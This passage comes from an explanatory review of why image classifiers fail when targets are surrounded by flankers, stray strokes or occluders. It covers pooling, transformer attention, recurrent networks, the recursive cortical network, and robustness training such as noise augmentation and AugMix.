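If pooling occurs, adding flankers should never make the target easier to identify. In the table above, another edge in the first half can raise the largest value but can't restore the difference between a target with an edge and one without. *Why vision is not both hierarchical and feedforward* derives the same prediction for pooling models of human vision, and also predicts from them that only nearby flankers should matter.

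Both predictions fail for people. *The Irreducibility of Vision* (Herzog, 2022) describes experiments with a vernier, a pair of vertical lines with one shifted slightly to the left or right. Observers looked at a point 9 degrees away from the vernier and had to say which way the line was shifted. A square drawn around the vernier made this much harder. Adding three more squares on each side restored performance almost to the level without any square. The seven squares spanned 17 degrees, while the shift was only one or two sixtieths of a degree.

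Researchers call this uncrowding, and it depends on the whole arrangement. Replacing some squares with stars brings the crowding back. *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?* reports that flanking lines longer than the vernier also crowd it less than lines of the same length, although longer lines add more edge. Herzog attributes uncrowding to people grouping the squares into a row of their own, which separates them from the vernier.

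Grouping takes time. Morea, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of vision*, flanked a vernier with lines, rectangles or drawings of cubes. At 20 milliseconds all three crowded it equally. At 160 milliseconds the rectangles and cubes crowded it much less, while the lines crowded it as much as before.

Supporters of pooling can partly reply with models that keep many statistics of each region instead of a single value. *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* considers such a model for an experiment in which large flankers crowded the target less than small ones did. The statistics preserved the flankers' size, which might serve as a cue, but still obscured the target, so the model needs improvement to explain why large flankers do less harm.

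Whether feedforward networks can show uncrowding depends on their training. In *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020) trained networks on verniers and groups of shapes, but never on both together. When tested with both, capsule networks showed uncrowding, but an ordinary feedforward network and two networks with ordinary feedback connections did not.

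Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, got a different result with VGG19, a purely feedforward network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on pictures with a vernier and flankers in separate places, and tested it on pictures with the vernier inside the flankers. When they trained only the last layer, accuracy fell to chance with any number of flankers. When they trained the whole network, some copies did badly with one flanker and better with each additional one. Only about two of the seven copies that learned the task showed this clearly, and AlexNet couldn't learn to judge flanked verniers.

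A feedforward network can group flankers in principle, but standard ImageNet training doesn't seem to teach it to do so. Uncrowding would be good evidence that a classifier does more than pool, but a tester should not expect it from a network trained only on photographs.

### Attention as a mixer

Vision transformers have no pooling cells, but the weighted averages in their attention layers also mix patches. For patch i, with v_j as the list of numbers from patch j:

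new list = Σ_j w_ij v_j, with w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The score s_ij measures how well the key of patch j matches the query of patch i. Distance affects the result only through the scores, so a similar flanker far away can receive more weight than a dissimilar one close by.

For example, suppose a patch on the target takes information from another target patch that scores 3, ten background patches that each score 0, and one flanker patch. If the flanker patch also scores 3, it and the other target patch each get 40% of the weight. If it scores 0, it gets 3% and the other target patch gets 65%. With four flanker patches that each score 3, the other target patch's share drops to 18%. So the similarity and number of flankers matter here as well.

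A transformer can avoid pooling nearby marks with the target if its attention scores depend on which object a patch belongs to. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge from the features of two patches whether they lie on the same object. It was right for 90.2% of pairs in DINOv2-Large, a transformer trained without labels, and 82.9% in CLIP. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6%. The network uses this information, since removing it from the features made the network perform worse.

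The information is less reliable for neighbours that look alike. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that the same kind of classifier was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. The gap remained when distances and sizes were matched, and it was about twice as large as raw similarity between the features would produce. This resembles the effect of similarity on human crowding. However, Singal measured only what a classifier can extract from the features, not how often the transformer mislabels a picture.

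Vision-language models make related errors. According to *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), their attention during a search task goes mainly to distractors that share a feature with the target, such as its colour or shape. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) attributes failures with several objects to overlap between the directions that represent different concepts.

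Two older results are consistent with pooling. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), models made more mistakes describing scenes with more objects, and the most when the objects shared features. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that models read letters better when the letters were farther apart, and that most of them counted shapes better when the shapes did not overlap. The models tested are now two years old, so these results are better evidence of pooling than of current error rates.

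Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, located where the loss occurs in one such encoder. They kept SigLIP, a transformer trained on captioned pictures, unchanged and compared four ways of reading its 729 patches: a plain average, the encoder's own summary, a readout that learned which patches to weight more heavily without being told where the target was, and a readout that received only the target's patches.

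Each drawn scene contained one small target among 10 to 50 distractors. In the first test the model had to give the target's colour and shape, and in the second only its shape. In the third, it answered two questions about one photograph, each about the colour of a different object of the same kind. An answer counted only if the model also got a matched case right, either an edited picture or the other question.

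| Way of reading the patches | Colour and shape | Shape only | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Encoder's own summary | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Learned weighting | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Target's patches only | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |

If an edit to the target changes M of N patches by an average of Δ, the plain average changes by about (M/N) × Δ. A target 14 pixels wide overlaps at most four of SigLIP's patches, so the average changes by at most 4/729, or about 0.5%, of Δ. This dilution alone does little harm, because every method was at least 99.6% accurate when the target appeared alone. The distractors cause the problem, and by Michalkiewicz and colleagues' measure, changing them altered the average 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did.

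The colour-and-shape test is close to a worst case for averaging because its edits swapped features between the target and another object, which left the picture's feature totals unchanged. Averaging did better on the shape test, which had no such swaps, but still scored about 35 points below the learned weighting.

The target's patches alone gave nearly perfect answers, so SigLIP's attention layers had not mixed the drawn objects beyond recovery. The information disappeared in the final step, when the readout combined all the patches. ResNet-50's final averaging step could lose information in the same way.

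### Varying the spacing and number of flankers

To test for pooling, a tester keeps the target's pixels and position fixed and changes only the marks beside it. In one series, the tester moves a single flanker away in steps, starting with a gap of one pixel. In another, the gap stays fixed and the number of flankers increases, for instance from one to two, four and six. The tester should measure the gap in the picture the network receives, after any shrinking. With 1,000 pictures per condition, the margin of error is about three percentage points at 50% accuracy.

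| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy recovers as the gap grows | pooling or filters that cover both marks |
| The gap makes little difference, but each added flanker lowers accuracy | averaging over the whole picture, or attention to similar objects |
| Accuracy falls with the first flankers and recovers with more | grouping of the flankers |
| Wrong answers usually name the flanker | the network picks the wrong object |

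The last result can appear only if the flankers come from the network's output classes. Other flankers are still useful for the first three results.

Shifting the whole picture is another way to check for pooling. In the worked example, the target's edge at position 3 and the flanker's edge at position 4 fall into the same half. Shifting the picture one step to the right moves the edges to positions 4 and 5, so they no longer share a pooled value. If accuracy rises and falls as the target and flanker shift together, but stays steady when the target is shown without the flanker, the borders of the pooling cells are probably the cause.

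For a transformer, the tester can freeze the encoder and train two small readouts on the same flanked pictures, one on the average of the patches and one that learns to weight them. If only the second works, the features still contain information about the target, and a new readout may be enough. If both fail, the tester can train a readout on the target's patches alone. If that also fails, the encoder has lost or mixed the information, so changing the readout won't help.

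## Checking whether the network can separate the target from added strokes

A network can represent a stray stroke separately from the target and still count it as evidence for the wrong digit. To avoid this, it needs a step that works out which strokes belong to the target. One hypothesis is that ordinary feedforward networks, in which activity flows only from input to output, lack this step and add up the evidence from all strokes in the picture.

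The final layers of the small digit classifier that Spoerer and colleagues used show how this could happen. For each feature j, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the picture, m_j. The score for digit k is

s_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj m_j

where the w_kj are learned weights and b_k is a constant. Because m_j carries no record of position, a corner on a stray piece of a 7 raises the score for 7 as much as a corner on the target would.

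On this account, deleting part of a digit only lowers some of the m_j, while covering it with pieces of other digits can also raise others, which adds false evidence. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* describes a test of deletion alone. The researchers masked round patches of object pictures and blurred the patches' borders to add as few new edges as possible, because their model could not tell whether an edge belonged to the object or to the thing covering it.

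The 2005 experiment on letters with arcs fits this distinction. Thick arcs in the letter's colour did far more harm than equally thick arcs in the background colour, which only removed pieces of the letter.

### Digits under pieces of other digits

Spoerer and colleagues designed a test in which only the clutter is difficult. Every target is a computer-drawn digit in the same font, size and colour, and only its position varies. The researchers cut random pieces out of randomly chosen digits and laid 10, 30 or 50 of these pieces over the target. They drew the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them to 32 by 32. For each number of pieces, there were 100,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures.

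They compared six networks, each with two convolutional layers. Three were feedforward: a plain one, one with twice as many features, and one with 5-by-5 filters instead of 3-by-3. The two larger ones were controls, because recurrent connections add parameters (learned numbers), and extra parameters alone might improve a network's performance.

The other three networks were recurrent. Lateral connections feed a layer's output back into the same layer, and top-down connections feed the second layer's output back into the first. These networks processed each picture in four time steps. In a layer with lateral connections, the activity at step t, before the network sets negative values to zero, is

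z(t) = W·x(t) + L·h(t − 1) + b

where x(t) is the input from the layer below, h(t − 1) is the layer's own output one step earlier, W and L are learned filters, and b is a constant. A response at one position can therefore strengthen or weaken a nearby response one step later.

The table gives the percentage of digits that each network misclassified. Random guessing would get 90% wrong. The last column shows errors on clean digits after training on pictures with 50 fragments.

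| Network | Parameters | 10 fragments | 30 fragments | 50 fragments | Clean digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | 9,898 | 6.24 | 40.73 | 75.63 | 79.37 |
| Feedforward, more features | 38,218 | 4.23 | 31.16 | 68.49 | 69.88 |
| Feedforward, wider filters | 26,794 | 1.73 | 11.68 | 29.58 | 0.34 |
| Top-down connections | 19,114 | 1.30 | 7.31 | 17.01 | 3.10 |
| Lateral connections | 28,330 | 0.77 | 3.72 | 11.13 | 2.11 |
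| Lateral and top-down | 37,546 | 0.80 | 3.70 | 9.32 | 0.55 |

Every recurrent network beat every feedforward one at each level of debris. The number of parameters doesn't explain this, since the network with the most parameters was among the worst. Adding top-down connections to lateral ones helped only under the heaviest debris.

The last column is the best evidence for the hypothesis. The network with wider filters was trained only on digits under heavy debris, yet it misread just 0.34% of clean ones. It had therefore learned what the digits look like, but it still misread 29.58% of them under debris. The plain feedforward network did slightly worse on clean digits than on covered ones, so it had hardly learned the digits, and its errors are weak evidence of whether it can separate strokes.

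Wider filters helped the feedforward network a great deal, which suggests that part of the recurrent advantage comes from processing more of the image at once. They enlarge the second layer's 8-by-8-pixel patches to 14 by 14, and lateral connections enlarge them to 20 by 20 by the fourth step. Spoerer and colleagues offer the same explanation for the wider filters' performance.

No people took the test, and 50 fragments may cover so much of a digit that people would fail too. Spoerer and colleagues trained each network only once per condition, saying that repeated training gives very similar results.

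In a second test, called digit clutter, three, four or five whole digits overlap and the network must name them all. Recurrent connections helped less here than in the first test, though they should have helped more if they assigned each stroke to its digit. With five digits, the best recurrent network got 11.50% wrong, the feedforward network with wider filters 13.97%, and the network with only top-down connections 15.80%.

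One possible reason is that the recurrent connections mainly suppress irrelevant strokes, which doesn't help when every stroke matters. Another is that five overlapping digits hide so much of one another that no network could do much better. Spoerer and colleagues also mention that the connections might fill in hidden parts of the target or help identify which object each border belongs to. They did not test which of these the networks had learned.

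### An unexpected advantage under noise

Spoerer and colleagues expected recurrent connections not to help under Gaussian noise. Adding independent noise to each pixel doesn't change the best linear filter for detecting a fixed feature, so feeding the responses back should help little. They tested this on MNIST digits, with noise measured against each pixel's normal spread. The figures are again percentages of digits misread.

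| Network | No noise | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, wider filters | 1.43 | 4.04 | 17.44 |
| Top-down connections | 0.95 | 1.82 | 8.69 |
| Lateral connections | 0.95 | 2.01 | 11.51 |
| Lateral and top-down | 0.95 | 1.96 | 8.85 |

The recurrent networks also did better under noise, which weakens the hypothesis. Noise contains no strokes to assign to an object, so at least part of the recurrent advantage must come from something more general, such as extra steps of computation. Part of it may still be specific to strokes, since the feedforward network made about twice as many errors as the network with both kinds of connection under the stronger noise, but three times as many under heavy debris. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different digits.

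Lateral connections did better than top-down ones under debris but worse under strong noise. *KerCNNs* (2019), a paper on networks whose lateral connections have a built-in geometry, concludes that ordinary recurrence may help against noise-like changes but gives a network no mechanism for completing broken contours.

### Explaining away a stray line

Explaining away means lowering belief in one cause of the evidence because another cause already accounts for it. Suppose a picture shows the strokes of a 3 with an extra mark on the left, where an 8 would have its closing curves. The mark could be part of an 8 or a stray line next to a 3. Suppose also that 8 and 3 are equally likely, that one picture in ten has a stray line in that place, and that the mark appears whenever the digit is an 8 or the line is there.

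Two more observations help to decide between them:

- The mark runs on past the top and bottom of the digit. A stray line does this 80% of the time, and the curves of an 8 appear to do it 1% of the time.
- There is no curve beside the mark. An 8 without a stray line always shows its curves. If there is a line, it hides them one time in five.

Each cell in the table is the starting probability multiplied by the probability of everything observed so far. The bottom row gives the 8's share of each column's total.

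| Digit and line | At the start | Mark on the left | Mark runs past the digit | No curve beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, no line | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| 8, line | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 3, no line | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, line | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probability of an 8 | 50% | 91% | 53% | 17% |

The mark alone makes an 8 very likely. Once the mark's length suggests a stray line, that line explains the mark, and the probability of an 8 falls almost to its initial value. The missing curve then makes a 3 more likely.

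A classifier that adds up evidence with fixed weights can't properly separate the digit from added strokes. The mark is ten times as likely with an 8 as with a 3, so the classifier adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the 8's lead whenever the mark appears. When the mark runs past the digit, it should add only about 0.1. The classifier could subtract a fixed 2.2 for every long line, but that would also penalize a genuine 8 with a long line on its right.

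A feedforward network with several layers can overcome this. One unit can detect long lines and switch off the unit for closing curves at the same place. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* describes an early example, a version of the neocognitron, one of the first feedforward pattern-recognition networks. It could recognise partly hidden objects after researchers added a layer that suppressed responses to the contours of whatever hid them. The network needed feedback only to reconstruct the hidden parts. Since feedforward networks can compute the separation in principle, the hypothesis is about what they learn in practice.

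### Deeper networks and the order of recognition

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, argue that earlier comparisons favoured recurrent networks. Spoerer and colleagues' digits did not vary in shape, and their networks had only two hidden layers. Kang and colleagues instead trained 23 kinds of network on pictures of two overlapping items from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes and accessories. The items were T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots. The front item hid 50% to 75% of the rear one, and the networks had to name both.

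Accuracy depended mostly on computational depth, the number of times the network multiplies its input by weights and applies a nonlinear function before producing an output. Each time step of a recurrent network adds to its depth. Accuracy rose with depth and levelled off beyond about eight steps. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network, which ran for ten time steps. But recurrent networks did far better than feedforward networks with the same number of parameters, because they reuse their weights at every time step.

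Kang and colleagues then tested for explaining away. They trained recurrent networks to name the front item at the next-to-last step and the rear item at the last. Nearly all of these networks recognised the rear item better than copies trained to name only the rear item. Feedforward networks that named both items at once did slightly worse on the rear item than copies trained on it alone. Naming the rear item first did not help with the front one, which was fully visible, and this rules out the possibility that any second training task improves accuracy.

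They also replaced the network's internal activity after the first step with activity from a picture that had the same rear item but a different front item. Accuracy on the rear item fell clearly, while accuracy on the front item barely changed. So the network had been using information about the front item to recognise the one behind it.

Feedback was not essential. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that named the front item at a middle layer and the rear item at a later one. These networks recognised the rear item better than versions that named the items in the reverse order. The benefit came from recognising the occluder first and leaving enough layers to use the result. The gain was modest in all these experiments.

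A digit classifier's training labels may matter more than its architecture. Training only on the digit's label does not directly reward a network for identifying a stray line, so even a recurrent network may never learn to separate the line from the digit. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test thin strokes. They placed whole objects in front of the target, hiding at least half of it.

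In another experiment, they gave a network a picture of overlapping items and a separate picture of the front item, and trained it to draw the rear item as if nothing covered it, refining the drawing over five steps. A classifier trained only on uncovered items was about 20% less accurate on covered ones, but on the redrawn items it did almost as well as a classifier trained on covered ones. The method worked much less well when the rear item was randomly shifted and rotated, unless other networks first undid those changes.

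### What people do with a covered object

People also seem to use knowledge of the occluder. Kang and colleagues showed online volunteers a single object, then a scene in which one object partly covered another, and asked them to name the covered one. Volunteers got 76.5% right when the single object was the occluder and 72.5% when it was a random object. They also answered slightly faster when they had seen the occluder (0.935 seconds versus 0.974). Only 41 of 182 volunteers passed the checks for attention and response time. The first picture may also have helped by showing people which object not to name.

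Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured how long the brain takes to recognize objects. They showed 15 people objects for 34 milliseconds each while recording the magnetic fields of their brain activity with magnetoencephalography. They then trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which object a person was looking at.

| | Object fully visible | 60% covered |
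|---|---|---|
| Recordings first identify the object | 79 ms | 123 ms |
| Identification is most accurate | 139 ms | 199 ms |

In half of the trials, a changing pattern appeared after the picture. Researchers think this pattern interrupts feedback in the brain but leaves the first forward sweep mostly intact. It had no significant effect when the object was fully visible. When 60% of the object was covered and the pattern followed, researchers could no longer identify the object from the recordings, and people also named fewer objects correctly.

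Rajaei and colleagues had people and networks sort the same pictures into cars, motorbikes, deer and camels. AlexNet matched people on fully visible objects but did much worse than they did on covered ones. A recurrent version of ResNet matched people on both. Both networks had been trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of them, using two levels of covering, and tested it on a third.

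The delay shows that people need more processing for covered objects, but a longer chain of forward steps could also cause it. The network comparison has the same weakness because the recurrent ResNet, unrolled over time, is equivalent to a very deep feedforward network. Rajaei and colleagues think the main difference between the recurrent ResNet and AlexNet is the number of nonlinear steps. Neither network learned its features from covered objects, so the result doesn't show what a deep feedforward network could do after such training.

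In Rajaei and colleagues' study, covering part of an object delayed recognition by about 60 milliseconds, while earlier studies found a delay of about 100 milliseconds when part of the object was simply missing. The researchers suggest that a visible occluder makes the task easier for people, perhaps because it shows where the missing part would be. But a visible occluder made of strokes should make the task harder for a network that adds up strokes. The two delays come from different studies with different pictures, so this contrast is only suggestive.

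### The recursive cortical network

The recursive cortical network reads by searching for the letters that best explain the whole picture. Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious described it in a 2017 paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. It is a probabilistic model of how pictures arise, with separate parts for contours and surfaces.

The contour part is a hierarchy in which short line segments form corners and curves, and these form letters. The model groups slightly different versions of each feature into a set, called a pool, and uses one version at a time, so each feature can shift or bend a little. Lateral connections between neighbouring pools favour versions that join into a continuous outline. Without these connections, the parts of a letter could move apart independently, and the model would lose information in the same way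 that ordinary networks do when they pool.

The surface part assumes that brightness changes gradually except where a contour interrupts it. This lets the model recognise the same A whether it is solid black or filled with a pattern.

To read a picture, the model uses message passing. Each part sends its neighbours numbers that express how well its possible states fit the evidence so far, and updates its own state from the numbers it receives. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, describe the process, which has four main stages:

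1. Edges in the picture activate line segments, then corners and curves, and finally candidate letters. Some candidates are false.
2. Starting from each strong candidate, the model works back down to find the segments that would form that letter. This traces the letter's outline in the picture, so recognition and segmentation happen together.
3. Candidates that need the same edges compete for them. If one candidate accounts for an edge, the others lose the support that the edge gave them.
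4. The model settles on a set of letters that together explain the picture well. The method is approximate and doesn't guarantee the best set.

George and colleagues illustrate the competition with a small network of three features and three pixels. Feature a turns on pixels 1 and 2, feature b turns on all three, and feature c turns on pixels 2 and 3. When all three pixels are on, the first forward pass supports every feature. Suppose each feature is present with probability 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration. Then b occurs alone with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, while a and c occur together without b with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Feature b alone is therefore nine times as likely as a and c together, and the later passes turn off a and c.

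The same thing happens with whole letters. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) shows strokes that look like an m on their own but are better read as "un" in the wider picture. The model must then stop counting those strokes as evidence for an m. It also allows a pixel to be on with no feature behind it, though this lowers the probability of the interpretation. That should let it leave a stray line out of every letter, but it might still treat a line that resembles part of a letter as belonging to one. ABS, the model that coped best with zigzags on MNIST digits, works on a similar principle.

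Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one model solved 66.6% of puzzles from reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. The company considers a CAPTCHA broken once a program solves 1% of its puzzles. Versions of the model tuned to a single CAPTCHA style solved up to 90%. The paper also reports that the model outperformed deep networks on a benchmark of text in photographs while using 300 times less training data.

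Vicarious found that a convolutional network trained on CAPTCHAs did poorly after small changes in the spacing between letters, while the recursive cortical network stayed accurate. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli report that types of noise absent from training hurt a convolutional network much more than their model. All these results come from the people who built the recursive cortical network, and Vicarious made its own pictures for the spacing tests.

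### The role of training data

In 2013, a feedforward network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on millions of examples read nearly all of the hardest reCAPTCHA text, with no separate step for assigning strokes to letters. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of recurrence in vision, nevertheless calls the later recursive cortical network the first program to beat text CAPTCHAs reliably.

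So a feedforward network can learn to read through clutter, but it may need more data than the recursive cortical network, which starts with assumptions that an ordinary network has to learn from examples, such as that outlines are continuous and that objects can hide one another. The comparison is loose because the two systems read different sets of puzzles, and much of the feedforward network's success may depend on having trained on the same kind of distortion as in the test. The spacing result suggests that such a network may learn the arrangements in its training pictures without learning that letters are separate objects.

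Kang and colleagues' results fit this view. Deep feedforward networks learned to recognise covered objects almost as well as recurrent ones, but needed more parameters. A feedforward network's failure on unfamiliar strokes is therefore weak evidence that its design is the cause. The network may have been trained on too few cluttered pictures.

### Long curves and overlapping letters

Two artificial tests measure grouping more directly. In Pathfinder, the network must determine whether one of several dashed curves joins two dots. In the cluttered ABC test, it must determine whether two dots lie on the same letter when two letters overlap. Both tests depend on which marks belong together, so naming the shapes is not enough.

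Long curves are hard to follow partly because filters are small. A 3-by-3 filter passes information one pixel further in each direction, so following a curve for 100 pixels takes about 100 layers or time steps. A recurrent layer can take all these steps with one set of weights. Shrinking the feature maps shortens the distance, but it also merges neighbouring curves. *Going in circles is the way forward* describes a model with lateral connections that was competitive with leading feedforward networks at joining contours while using far fewer parameters.

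*Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping* (2019) compared networks on both tests at several levels of difficulty. Lateral connections helped when the only cue was how the marks lined up, as in Pathfinder. Top-down connections helped when knowledge of the object could guide the grouping, as with letters. Of the networks tested, including ResNets and U-Nets (which label every pixel), only a recurrent one with both kinds of connection solved both tests at every difficulty. Its answers also agreed with people's significantly more than the ResNets' and U-Nets' answers did.

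These results are for networks from 2019, and the strongest feedforward networks are now much larger. For models from 2026, the nearest equivalent to cluttered ABC is the test with outlined and shaded phrases described earlier, in which people read both layers but the models read only one. That test required full transcription, so its scores cannot be compared with those from yes-or-no questions about two dots.

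### Testing for false evidence

A tester can check whether a classifier combines strokes from different objects by taking all the added fragments from one wrong digit. For example, one version of the test could place fragments of a 7 over a 3, and a second could cover the same parts of the 3 with fragments of a 4. If the answer "7" is much more common in the first version, the network is using the fragments as evidence for a 7. A third version fills the same areas with the background colour, which shows how many errors come from hiding parts of the target without adding strokes.

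The tester can also train a copy of the network with an extra input that shows the added strokes alone on a blank background. If this copy does much better on new pictures than one trained without the extra input, the target is still readable and the original network struggles to tell which strokes to ignore. If both copies do equally badly, the strokes have probably hidden too much of the target. Testing both copies on clean digits is a useful control, because a network that hasn't learned the digits, like Spoerer and colleagues' plain one, will fail whatever the tester adds.

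## Repair by training on altered pictures and on more data

Once a weakness is known, training the network on pictures that expose it can often repair it. For instance, training a small digit classifier on digits with added zigzags brought its accuracy on such digits almost back to its accuracy on clean ones. Protecting a network against additions that nobody anticipated is harder, and most of the methods below aim to do that.

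### The training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on labelled pictures. The usual loss ℓ is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. With data augmentation, the network minimises

(1 − q) × E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + q × E[ℓ(f(A(x, s)), y)]

Here x is a clean picture, y its label, A a random alteration of strength s, q the share of altered pictures, and E an average over the training set. Both terms use the same label y, so the alteration must not change what the picture shows. If a random line turned a 1 into a 7, for example, the network would be trained to label a 7 as a 1.

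If the tester knows which alterations the classifier will encounter, A, the set of alterations used in training, should include them. Otherwise A should be varied, for the reasons given earlier in discussing Mintun and colleagues' work on similar alterations.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tuned the strength σ of the noise added to training pictures. The best value was about 0.5 both for ResNet-50 on photographs and for a small network on digits, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ stops at 0.38. Drawing σ from the five ImageNet-C values gave about two percentage points less accuracy than σ = 0.5 did on the corruption types that contain no noise.

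A network trained only on noisy pictures can become too specialised to that noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on n pixel values has a length close to σ√n, or about 2.8 for σ = 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values. All the training pictures therefore lie about that far from their clean originals, and the training objective doesn't control how the network behaves on pictures closer to the originals. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that such a network had its lowest loss near the noise strength it had trained on and a higher loss on clean pictures, which they call σ-overfitting.

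Leaving half the training pictures clean largely fixed this. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 80.5% when noise was added to every training picture and 85.0% when it was added to half, each at its best σ. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 47.5% with no noise, 46.7% with noise on every picture and 55.2% with noise on half.

Training on noisy pictures can lower accuracy on clean ones, by an amount that depends on the recipe. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% without training noise to 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and 72.4% at σ = 0.8. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network, kept half of each batch clean, and lost only 0.2 points at σ = 0.5. The tester should score the old and new networks on the same clean test set. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, an accuracy near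 76% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so smaller differences mean little.

### Why tuned noise worked when earlier attempts failed

Rusak and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% by training it on images with added noise. Part of this gain was expected, because three of the 15 corruption types are noise. But accuracy on the other twelve also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Glass blur improved from 27% to 38% and pixelation from 45% to 55%, while contrast stayed at 39% and fog fell from 46% to 44%.

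This seems to conflict with the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks trained on one kind of noise scored near chance on another. The type of network can't be the reason, since both studies used ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues point to the strength of the noise. The widest uniform noise in 2018 had a standard deviation of 0.52 and was added to photographs reduced to 30% of their contrast. This corresponds to about 1.7 at full contrast, ignoring clipping. The 2018 networks were also trained from scratch, and those trained on a single kind of noise had no clean pictures in their training data.

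The tests also differed. The 2018 result came from training on one heavy noise and testing on another, while Rusak and colleagues averaged over blur, weather and digital changes, many of them mild. A model could gain 4.8 points on that average and still fail completely on one hard pair of training and test noises.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports a smaller gain for another network, InceptionV3, whose accuracy on the published ImageNet-C files rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues trained the same type of network their way, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.2%. The remaining differences are the starting point and the mix of noise. The earlier network was trained from scratch, with noise of random strength on every picture. Rusak and colleagues found that starting from scratch did worse, but they didn't test the other differences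 separately.

They also trained a second, very small network to learn the noise distribution that causes the classifier the most errors. Training alternates between this generator and the classifier, which trains on images with the generated noise. The generator's filters cover one pixel, so the noise stays independent from pixel to pixel. A fifth of each batch uses noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to it. On the twelve corruption types other than noise, accuracy reached 47.7%, hardly better than with well-tuned Gaussian noise. A version with some 3-by-3 filters, which makes small blotches, helped more with snow.

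### Mixing many alterations

AugMix, from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, relies on variety instead of a single alteration. It makes each training picture as follows:

1. Take three copies of the photograph and apply a chain of one to three random edits to each, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of brightness levels.
2. Blend the three copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
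3. Blend the result with the original, using a random share m:

x' = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

The last step keeps the picture recognisable, since long chains of edits can otherwise ruin it. Hendrycks and colleagues removed edits that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

The second part of the method is a consistency loss. The network processes the clean photograph and two different mixtures of it, which gives three lists of class probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂. With M as their average, the training loss is

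ℓ(p₀, y) + λ × [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3

KL(p, M) adds up p(k) × ln(p(k)/M(k)) over the classes k, and is zero when p and M are equal. Suppose, with two classes, the network gives the correct one 90% on the clean photograph, 90% on one mixture and 30% on the other. The average M is then 70% for the correct class, and the bracketed term divided by 3 is about 0.19, compared with zero if all three answers agreed. The label term uses only the clean photograph, so the mixtures train the network to give steady answers.

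Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C, where a plain network misclassified 26.9% of the pictures. Random chains of edits alone lowered this to 17.0%, adding mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and the full method reached 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. Its error on clean pictures also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%, although the AugMix network trained for 180 passes through the data, which may account for some of this drop.

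Cutout blanks out a square of the photograph, and CutMix fills a rectangle with a piece of another photograph. MixUp, which blends two photographs and their labels, helped less. The table gives average error rates over four types of network.

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| MixUp | 5.2% | 23.5% |
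| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

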